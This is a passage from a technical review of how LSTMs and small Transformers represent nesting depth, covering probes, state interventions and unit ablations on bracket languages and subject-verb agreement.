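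Sennhauser and Berwick assume that an LSTM uses its limited memory efficiently and discards whatever is irrelevant, so information that a probe can decode should be relevant to the task. Consistent with this, their networks mostly discarded closed brackets. But they also argue that memory was not scarce, citing earlier work which found that LSTMs can store about one real number per hidden unit. A network with 50 units therefore had room for a lot of information it did not need.

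*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the state genuinely encodes a property. That encoding may still have no effect on the output. For example, the probe for total depth in Shuffle-2 would pass all three checks, although the network needs only the separate counts.

### Moving the depth by one

To test whether the network uses the depth, a researcher can change it in the middle of a string. Suppose a linear probe on the cell state computes $\hat{d} = v \cdot c + b$. The smallest edit that raises the decoded depth by one is

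$$c'_t = c_t + \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}, \qquad h'_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c'_t)$$

The decoded depth rises by exactly one because $v \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert^2 = 1$. The hidden state must also change, or the current prediction and the gates at the next symbol would still depend on the old cell state.

The researcher then runs the network from the edited state, feeds it closing brackets, and counts how many it accepts before it predicts that no bracket is open. For example, the hand-built Dyck-1 counter holds 2 after `((`. When the edit raises this to 3, the network accepts three closing brackets instead of two.

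| What the state contains | Expected result of the edit |
|---|---|
| a counter that the network uses | exactly one more closing bracket, whatever the depth was |
| a stack | one more closing bracket of a definite type if the edit adds a whole item, otherwise little or no change |
| an unused correlate of depth | no more change than an equally large edit in a random direction causes |

A network that stores a stack may not respond to an edit of its depth, because depth alone does not specify which bracket to add. In the network that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand, a stack with two bracket types and three slots takes 12 units, and the depth is the sum of their values. The smallest edit that raises the depth by one therefore adds 1/12 to every unit. At the next symbol, the network adds its two halves together, which gives each stored bit an error of 1/6, and a steep enough sigmoid rounds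 the bit back to 0 or 1. The network then continues as it would have without the edit, even though its predictions depend entirely on the stack.

To test for a stack, a researcher would have to replace one stored bracket with another. The states after `([` and `[[` differ only in the type of the lower bracket. If the researcher can copy the part that encodes this bracket from the second state into the first, a network with a stack should close the two brackets with `]]` instead of `])`. A counter would not explain this change, because both prefixes have the same depth.

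The direction that a probe reads may also differ from the direction in which the state normally moves. For example, if a network counts opening brackets in one unit and all symbols in another, the smallest edit that raises the depth reading by one adds 0.4 to the first count and subtracts 0.2 from the second, which no real string can do. If the network then behaves strangely, the cause may be the impossible state rather than the change in depth.

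Using states from real strings avoids much of this problem. The possible depths at any given position are two apart, so a researcher could average the difference between states whose depths differ by two and add the result to a new state. The network should then permit two more closing brackets. This method also works for Bhattamishra and colleagues' LSTM, whose probe has a hidden layer and so supplies no single direction.

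### Removing the depth from a Transformer

The closest experiments on bracket languages use Transformers. Tiwari and colleagues trained one-layer Transformers on Dyck-1 and the Shuffle languages, with strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Their depth probes ranged from linear probes to six-layer networks and read the 64-number final state at each position. Even the linear probes were highly accurate.

Tiwari and colleagues also applied the probes to a Transformer whose weights were compiled from a known algorithm for Dyck-1 by a program called Tracr. The probes recovered the depth from this network too. This makes it less likely that the probes would miss depth when it is present, but it doesn't show that they would fail to find depth in a network that doesn't use it.

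An untrained baseline would have been especially useful here. A Transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average over the symbols so far, and random weights can make that average nearly uniform. In a uniform average, the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets equals the depth divided by the number of symbols. Since the network also receives each symbol's position, an untrained Transformer could contain a lot of information about depth. Tiwari and colleagues report no such baseline, and they state that they make no causal claims.

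Singh used the same kind of Transformer to test whether the depth affects its predictions. From the weights of a linear probe for the depth of one bracket type, he extracted the main direction $w$, a vector of length 1 that accounts for more of the probe's weights than any other. He then removed this direction from each final state $h$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,w$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the state unchanged, and setting $\alpha = 1$ removes its entire component along $w$. On Shuffle-6, the Transformer's accuracy on individual positions fell as $\alpha$ increased, and its accuracy on whole strings fell to almost zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the stack representation is "causally necessary for model performance".

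The experiment shows that the output layer relies on something along this direction. But Singh edited only the final states and passed them straight to the output layer, without rerunning the rest of the network. The output layer computes $\sigma(Uh + b)$, so the edit changes the input to $\sigma$ by $-\alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,Uw$. The experiment therefore tests only whether the output weights $U$ respond to $w$, not how the network arrived at the depth. Singh describes this limit and suggests edits in the middle of the network as future work.

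The probe's direction may not represent a full count either. Predicting the legal symbols in Shuffle-6 requires only information about whether each type has an open bracket. A depth probe must also separate zero from the other depths, and its main direction could mostly encode that distinction. Removing the direction would then ruin the predictions even if the state distinguished only "none open" from "some open". Shifting the final state by one level would not show whether it contains a full count, because going from depth 2 to depth 3 does not change which symbols are legal next.

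The fall to nearly zero may also exaggerate how often the network errs at each position. If errors are independent, even 90% accuracy per position would leave only about 0.5% of 50-symbol strings entirely right. The random directions are a weak comparison too, because a random direction in a 64-dimensional space accounts for only 1/64 of a state's squared length on average, and the probe's direction may account for much more. A fairer comparison would have used edits that changed the states by equal amounts.

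### Swapping counts in recurrent networks

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, edited recurrent networks in the middle of a sequence and let them continue. They trained LSTMs and GRUs to read between 1 and 20 items followed by a trigger symbol, then produce one response per item and an end symbol. Apart from the trigger, this is the same problem as $a^nb^n$.

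They tested whether the networks hold a single count that rises with each item and falls with each response. They took one state from a target sequence and another from a source sequence, and replaced the target's count with the source's:

$$h^{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((1 - D)\,Q\,h^{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h^{\text{source}}\big)$$

For the LSTM, $h$ is the hidden state joined to the cell state. The matrix $Q$ rotates the state so that the count occupies certain coordinates, and $D$ selects those coordinates. Training adjusts $Q$ so that the network behaves correctly for the new count after a swap. The researchers then measure how often this works on swaps not used to train $Q$.

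In one example, the target sequence contains one item, the trigger, and one response, so its count is zero and the network should end the sequence. The source sequence has three items so far, so after the swap the network should produce three more responses before ending. An edited run counted as a success only if the network got all of these symbols right.

The LSTMs succeeded in 99.3% of runs when the items came in several kinds, in 98.9% when there was only one kind, and in 95.8% when the items and responses used the same symbol. In the version with several kinds of item, an alternative in which the network counts items and responses separately and compares the totals did much worse, with 54.2% for the count of items and 53.7% for the count of responses. These LSTMs therefore use the decodable count. They continue to update it after the edit and stop when it reaches zero, as the test with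 closing brackets would require.

Grant and colleagues also show that a plot can be misleading. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units visibly followed the count, much like the counting cells that Suzgun and colleagues plotted. But copying both units' values from source to target succeeded in only 39.9% of runs, and the failures were not simply off by one. Swapping a single direction that combined many units succeeded in 82.6% of runs on an LSTM of the same size. The paper describes the two units as entries of the hidden state. If the corresponding cell-state entries were not changed too, they would still have held the old count, which may explain some of the failures.

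The search for $Q$ raises the same concern as a powerful probe, because a flexible enough map might impose a count that the network does not have. Grant and colleagues tested this by letting $Q$ stretch and skew the state as well as rotate it. In the task with several kinds of item, the LSTM then fitted both hypotheses, with 99.3% for the single count and over 98% for each separate count. The single count is the difference between the other two, and the freer map can convert one description into the other. Only the results with pure rotations favour the single count.

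Not every hypothesis fit, even with the freer map. Grant and colleagues also tested the GRUs against a program that moves through a fixed interval in steps whose size depends on the number of items. In the task with several kinds of item, swaps based on this program succeeded in 72.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for swaps based on the single count.

GRU results also varied with the symbols in the task. With pure rotations, swapping the count succeeded in 94.6% of runs when the items came in several kinds, but in only 37.0% when the items and responses used the same symbol. The GRUs solved both versions, so one cannot tell from correct answers alone whether the count has its own part of the state. The researchers examined one GRU more closely and found that swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. They call such a count "graded" because it behaves partly like a position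 on a continuous scale.

The same study shows why tests on shallow Transformers cannot replace tests on LSTMs. When Grant and colleagues replaced the entire first-layer state at one position of a two-layer Transformer with a state from another sequence, the network kept its original count in 96.4% of runs. It did not depend on a running total because it recomputed the count from the earlier symbols at every step. They prove that a Transformer needs another attention layer for each step it carries a running total forward. The one-layer Transformers that Singh studied therefore cannot update a count as an LSTM does, and editing their states earlier would not change this.

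A literature search found no comparable intervention on a recurrent network trained on Dyck-2 or any other bracket language. The matching task lacks most of what makes bracket languages difficult. Its count changes direction only once, the trigger marks that change, and the network never has to remember the order of different types. An LSTM that uses a count in the matching task might still solve Dyck-2 with a stack, or with a lookup table that happens to make depth decodable.

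An intervention on brackets could also test whether a network can count past its trained depth. Suppose an LSTM trained to depth 10 has ten brackets open, and an edit adds one more. A network with a counter that extends beyond its training should permit eleven closing brackets, whereas one with a bounded shortcut could fail. Grant and colleagues kept every edited count at or below 20, the largest in training, so their LSTMs may use the count only within that range.

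## Do LSTMs track depth when the nesting is grammatical?

The networks described so far were trained on brackets or other bare symbols. In a sentence, the nested items are phrases and clauses, and usually nothing marks where they begin and end. Researchers have looked for a depth count in LSTMs trained on sentences, both with and without phrase boundaries marked in the text. They have also tested whether these networks can keep track of several subjects whose verbs have not yet appeared, which takes more than counting.

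### Newspaper sentences with brackets

Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, trained single-layer LSTM language models on Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus annotated with the phrase structure of each sentence. They set aside a tenth of the sentences for testing. The phrase "a nonexecutive director" took one of these forms:

| Version | What the network read | Entries in the cell state |
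|---|---|---|
| brackets only | `(()()())` | 100 |
| tags only | `(NP (DT DT) (JJ JJ) (NN NN) NP)` | 200 |
| words only | a nonexecutive director | 1,000 |

Two further versions, also with 1,000 entries, combined the words with either the brackets or the tags. The brackets-only version is a sample of Dyck-1 with the nesting patterns of English. The tags-only version resembles Dyck-k with about 70 bracket types, since its vocabulary has 140 symbols. Each tag is a single symbol, so the network has to learn that `NP)` closes `(NP`.

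After training, the forget gates cluster near 0 and 1. The amount each symbol adds to an entry of the cell state, which is the input gate times the candidate, clusters near −1, 0 and 1. Counting in an LSTM requires these saturated values, and as a result the cell state's values cluster around whole numbers. This happened even in the words-only network, whereas El-Naggar and colleagues found saturated gates in only a few of their single-unit LSTMs.

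An entry with whole-number values could be counting something other than depth, such as adjectives, but Shibata and colleagues also compared each entry with depth directly. The best single entry's correlation with depth was 0.9969 in the brackets-only network, 0.9978 when the text included words, and 0.9995 in a network trained on Lisp programs. If the depths had a standard deviation of 3 levels, a correlation of 0.9969 would mean a typical error of about a quarter of a level. In the network trained on brackets and words, this entry changed by about 1 at each bracket and ended every sentence near −2, so the network could use it to detect the end of a sentence. The corresponding entry of the hidden state followed depth much less closely.

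The tagged versions require more than a total count. No single entry followed verb-phrase depth as closely, but a weighted sum of all the entries correlated with it at 0.983 for tags only and 0.995 for tags with words. In the network trained on tags and words, 51 of the 1,000 entries were enough to tell with 99.1% accuracy whether a word was inside a verb phrase. Guessing would be right about 70% of the time.

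As with brackets, a stack with a slot for each level would produce the same figures, so they don't establish that the network counts verb phrases. The networks also rarely confused one closing tag with another, which suggests that they remembered the order of the open tags. However, every word has its own pair of tags, and in the tags-only version that pair closes as soon as it opens, so many closing tags require no memory beyond the last symbol.

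### Depth without brackets

In the words-only network, the cell state still correlated positively with the depth of verb phrases, but more weakly. Part of this correlation may come from the word's position, which is related to depth here too.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an English LSTM with two layers of 650 units that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. They defined the depth at each word as the number of phrases still open, and selected 4,033 words that evenly covered every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8, so position gave no information about depth. A linear probe on the hidden states still explained 85% of the variance in depth.

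With depths spread evenly from 3 to 8, that leaves a typical error of about two thirds of a level. The network therefore represented depth without any brackets to count, but much less exactly than the best single entry did on the bracketed text. The LSTM had to infer the boundaries from the words, and predicting the next word seldom requires an exact depth.

### Agreement depends on order

Grammatical agreement provides a test closer to Dyck-2. A subject works like an opening bracket whose type is its number, singular or plural, and its verb works like the closing bracket. In these two beginnings, both subjects still need a verb:

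| Beginning | Open subjects, in order | Verb forms required |
|---|---|---|
| The boy that the girls | singular, plural | like, knows |
| The boys that the girl | plural, singular | likes, know |

The depth and the counts are the same in both cases, as with `([` and `[(`, so the network has to remember, in order, whether each subject is singular or plural.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg made subject-verb agreement a standard test for LSTMs in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). Networks they trained specifically on agreement were wrong only 17% of the time when four nouns of the opposite number came between subject and verb, but their language model did worse than chance on the harder cases. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues trained a model that came close to human accuracy.

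### Units that hold a number

To find out how that model remembers a subject, Lakretz and colleagues set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn, an operation called ablation, and measured how often the model still preferred the right verb form. Two units had an exceptional effect:

| Beginning | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
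| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

Unit 776 tracks plural subjects and unit 988 tracks singular ones, but neither counts. The input gate opens at the subject and then closes, while the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb, so the cell keeps a single value that the nouns in between don't change. This is the "hold" operation of a counter machine, without the increments and decrements.

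Another unit, number 1150, helps control these gates. Its activity rises after the subject and drops only after the main verb, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its exceptionally strong connections to the two number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. Lakretz and colleagues found unit 1150 through their depth probe, where it had one of the largest weights, but its activity reflects whether the main verb is still to come rather than how many phrases are open.

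Ablating unit 1150 together with the other units with large probe weights made agreement across an intervening noun worse. The network therefore uses some of the units the probe reads depth from, but this doesn't show that it uses depth itself, since the effect could come from the signal in unit 1150.

Other work on agreement links stored information to predictions. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) traces the effect of the subject's number on the verb mainly to a single path through the network. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to guide changes to an LSTM's states, which strongly improved its predictions of the verb's number. Bracket studies lack this kind of intervention, although the experiment concerns a subject's number rather than its place in a stack.

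The English model also has at least ten less selective units, which record whether the latest noun is singular or plural and update when a new noun arrives. These units are enough for agreement in "the boy probably greets", where the subject is the only noun so far, and ablating either of the two long-range units alone does little harm there.

### Two subjects at once

A memory with one place for a distant subject and another for the latest noun should fail when it must hold two distant subjects at once. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this prediction on an Italian LSTM of the same design.

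They first repeated the ablations on this network and 19 others that differed only in their initial weights. When a singular noun followed a plural subject, removing just two units lowered average accuracy to chance. Removing more lowered it to about 10%, which means the networks treat singular as the default and mainly need to store plurals.

They then used sentences such as "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", in which the girl loves and the son avoids. When "next to the fathers" is absent, the inner subject is directly before its verb, and the memory for the latest noun can supply the number. With the phrase included, both subjects have to survive a distance. Different memories would lead to different results when the two subjects disagree in number:

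| Memory | Inner verb | Outer verb |
|---|---|---|
| depth only | no information about number | no information about number |
| one place, taken by the outer subject | usually wrong | right |
| a stack with two places | right | right |

The Italian LSTM did worse than chance on the inner verb and better than chance on the outer one, even though the outer subject is always further from its verb. This is consistent with a memory that holds only one item. As in Bernardy's LSTM, the outermost item was retained best, which is the opposite of what an overfull stack would produce.

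The network had enough units for a better solution. By Hewitt and colleagues' formula, four LSTM units are enough for a stack with two types and two levels, once the network can identify which words open and close a dependency. But a small stack helps little in training, because sentences with two long nested dependencies are rare in ordinary text.

The same LSTM made almost no errors on sentences where one dependency ended before the next began. Its main number unit returned to its resting level after the first verb and then stored the next subject's number. Distance alone therefore does not explain the LSTM's errors on nested dependencies.

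Lakretz and colleagues gave the same kinds of sentence to 61 native Italian speakers, who read them one word at a time and reported violations. People also missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. Their accuracy on the long inner dependency was slightly above chance (p = 0.028), and making that dependency longer did not significantly increase the effect of mismatched subjects. The comparison with the network is imperfect because the network chose between two verb forms before seeing the verb, while people had to notice a wrong form in a complete sentence. People who were reluctant to report violations would miss more errors even if they remembered both subjects.

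*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test in English. The LSTM was again worse than chance on the long inner dependency whenever the inner subject differed in number from the nouns on both sides of it. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", for instance, the outer subject and the noun just before the verb are both plural, so neither of the two memories found in 2019 would supply the singular that "holds" requires.

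Some of the English results do not fit the one-place account. With a short inner dependency, the LSTM made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one. The same paper tested four versions of GPT-2, a Transformer from 2019. They made almost no errors on short inner dependencies, but adding just three words lowered their accuracy to below chance in one condition. This kind of failure is therefore not specific to the LSTM's memory cells.

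### Training on deeper nesting

Rare nesting in ordinary text might explain why these networks hold only one distant subject. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, used an artificial grammar to make deep nesting common:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S &\to NP\ VP \mid NP\ S\ VP \\
NP &\to N \mid A\ NP \\
VP &\to V \mid A\ VP
\end{aligned}
$$

Each noun $N$ agrees in number with its verb $V$, and the adjective-like words $A$ have no number. All the nouns come before all the verbs, so every sentence has a bracket structure like `([[]])`. The depth therefore rises and then falls only once, as in $a^nb^n$, but the network has to recall whether each noun was singular or plural in reverse order, as with the bracket types in Dyck-2.

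The probability of another clause controls depth, and the probability of another $A$ controls length. Lakretz and colleagues set each probability to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which gave nine training sets of a million words. The deepest sets reached five levels. They tested the networks on depths from 1 to 10, with up to 32 filler words between one noun or verb and the next.

The LSTMs handled longer gaps than those in training, at least for a single dependency. The LSTM trained on the deepest and longest sentences was trained on gaps of at most 16 words and still succeeded at 32. None of the LSTMs generalized properly to deeper sentences, and accuracy was low even for some combinations of depth and distance within the training range.

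Accuracy varied with the verb's position in the sentence. The networks predicted the innermost verbs well even in sentences much deeper than those in training. Beyond depth 5, the LSTM trained on the deepest and longest sentences also did well on the outermost verb, but poorly on the verbs in the middle. People have similar trouble with middle verbs. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, give the example "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away". Psychologists have found that readers often accept such sentences when the middle verb, here "chased", is missing.

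Lakretz and colleagues report that an LSTM with an external stack was correct on almost all depths and distances within the training range but also failed on deeper sentences. This weakens the explanation that ordinary LSTMs fail only because their memory is too small. By contrast, Stack-RNNs scored almost perfectly on Dyck-2, though those tests used longer random strings and did not isolate depth.

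### Several numbers in one unit

In ablations of the LSTM with the deepest training set, a few units again mattered most. No single unit was essential for the innermost verb, but removing unit 23 brought accuracy near or below chance on several outer verbs with singular subjects. These included the middle and outermost verbs in sentences of depth 3.

Unit 23 does more than the number units in the English model. Just before the innermost verb, its average value clearly depends on whether the third noun is singular or plural. Before the middle verb it depends on the number of the second noun, and before the outermost verb on that of the first. Until their verbs arrive, the numbers of the earlier nouns still produce smaller differences in the unit's value. The main directions of variation in the whole hidden state show the same pattern, which Lakretz and colleagues call "fractal-like".

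This resembles the stack stored in one number, with older items in later digits. Such a code would help explain the limit on depth. It also fits another failure, since small differences are easily lost over time. In sentences of depth 2, putting 12 filler words between items caused the unit to lose track of whether the first noun was singular or plural.

But a stack stored in a single value should lose the outermost subject first, and this LSTM did well on the outermost verb. At depth 5, removing any of several other units also impaired the outer verbs, so unit 23 cannot hold the whole memory. The network may combine a compressed stack with separate storage for the first noun. To test this, researchers would have to switch one stored subject between singular and plural mid-sentence and check that only the matching verb changes.

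The cell state also contains something like a count. In sentences of depth 3, its main direction of variation has "counter-like dynamics", according to the paper's supplement. But every sentence in that test has its nouns and verbs at the same positions, so the plot cannot show whether this direction tracks the number of open subjects or elapsed time.

### What carries over from brackets

There is good evidence that LSTMs use a counter when the text contains explicit brackets of a single type. For agreement in ordinary text, the evidence favours a few dedicated units, supported by a unit that tracks the main clause. On the artificial grammar, LSTMs learned something closer to a bounded stack, but it worked unevenly even within the trained depths.

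Several findings from bracket strings therefore also apply to grammatical nesting. Gates can saturate in large networks, and extra depth causes more trouble than extra length. Results on how much nesting a network can handle carry over much less well. Bhattamishra and colleagues' LSTMs handled ten levels of Dyck-2, while the Italian LSTM, with 1,300 units, failed when it had to hold two distant subjects. In Dyck-2, every open bracket eventually determines a prediction. Predictions in ordinary text rarely depend on nesting in this way, and the words provide other clues, so an LSTM can predict most of the text well without learning to store a second subject.
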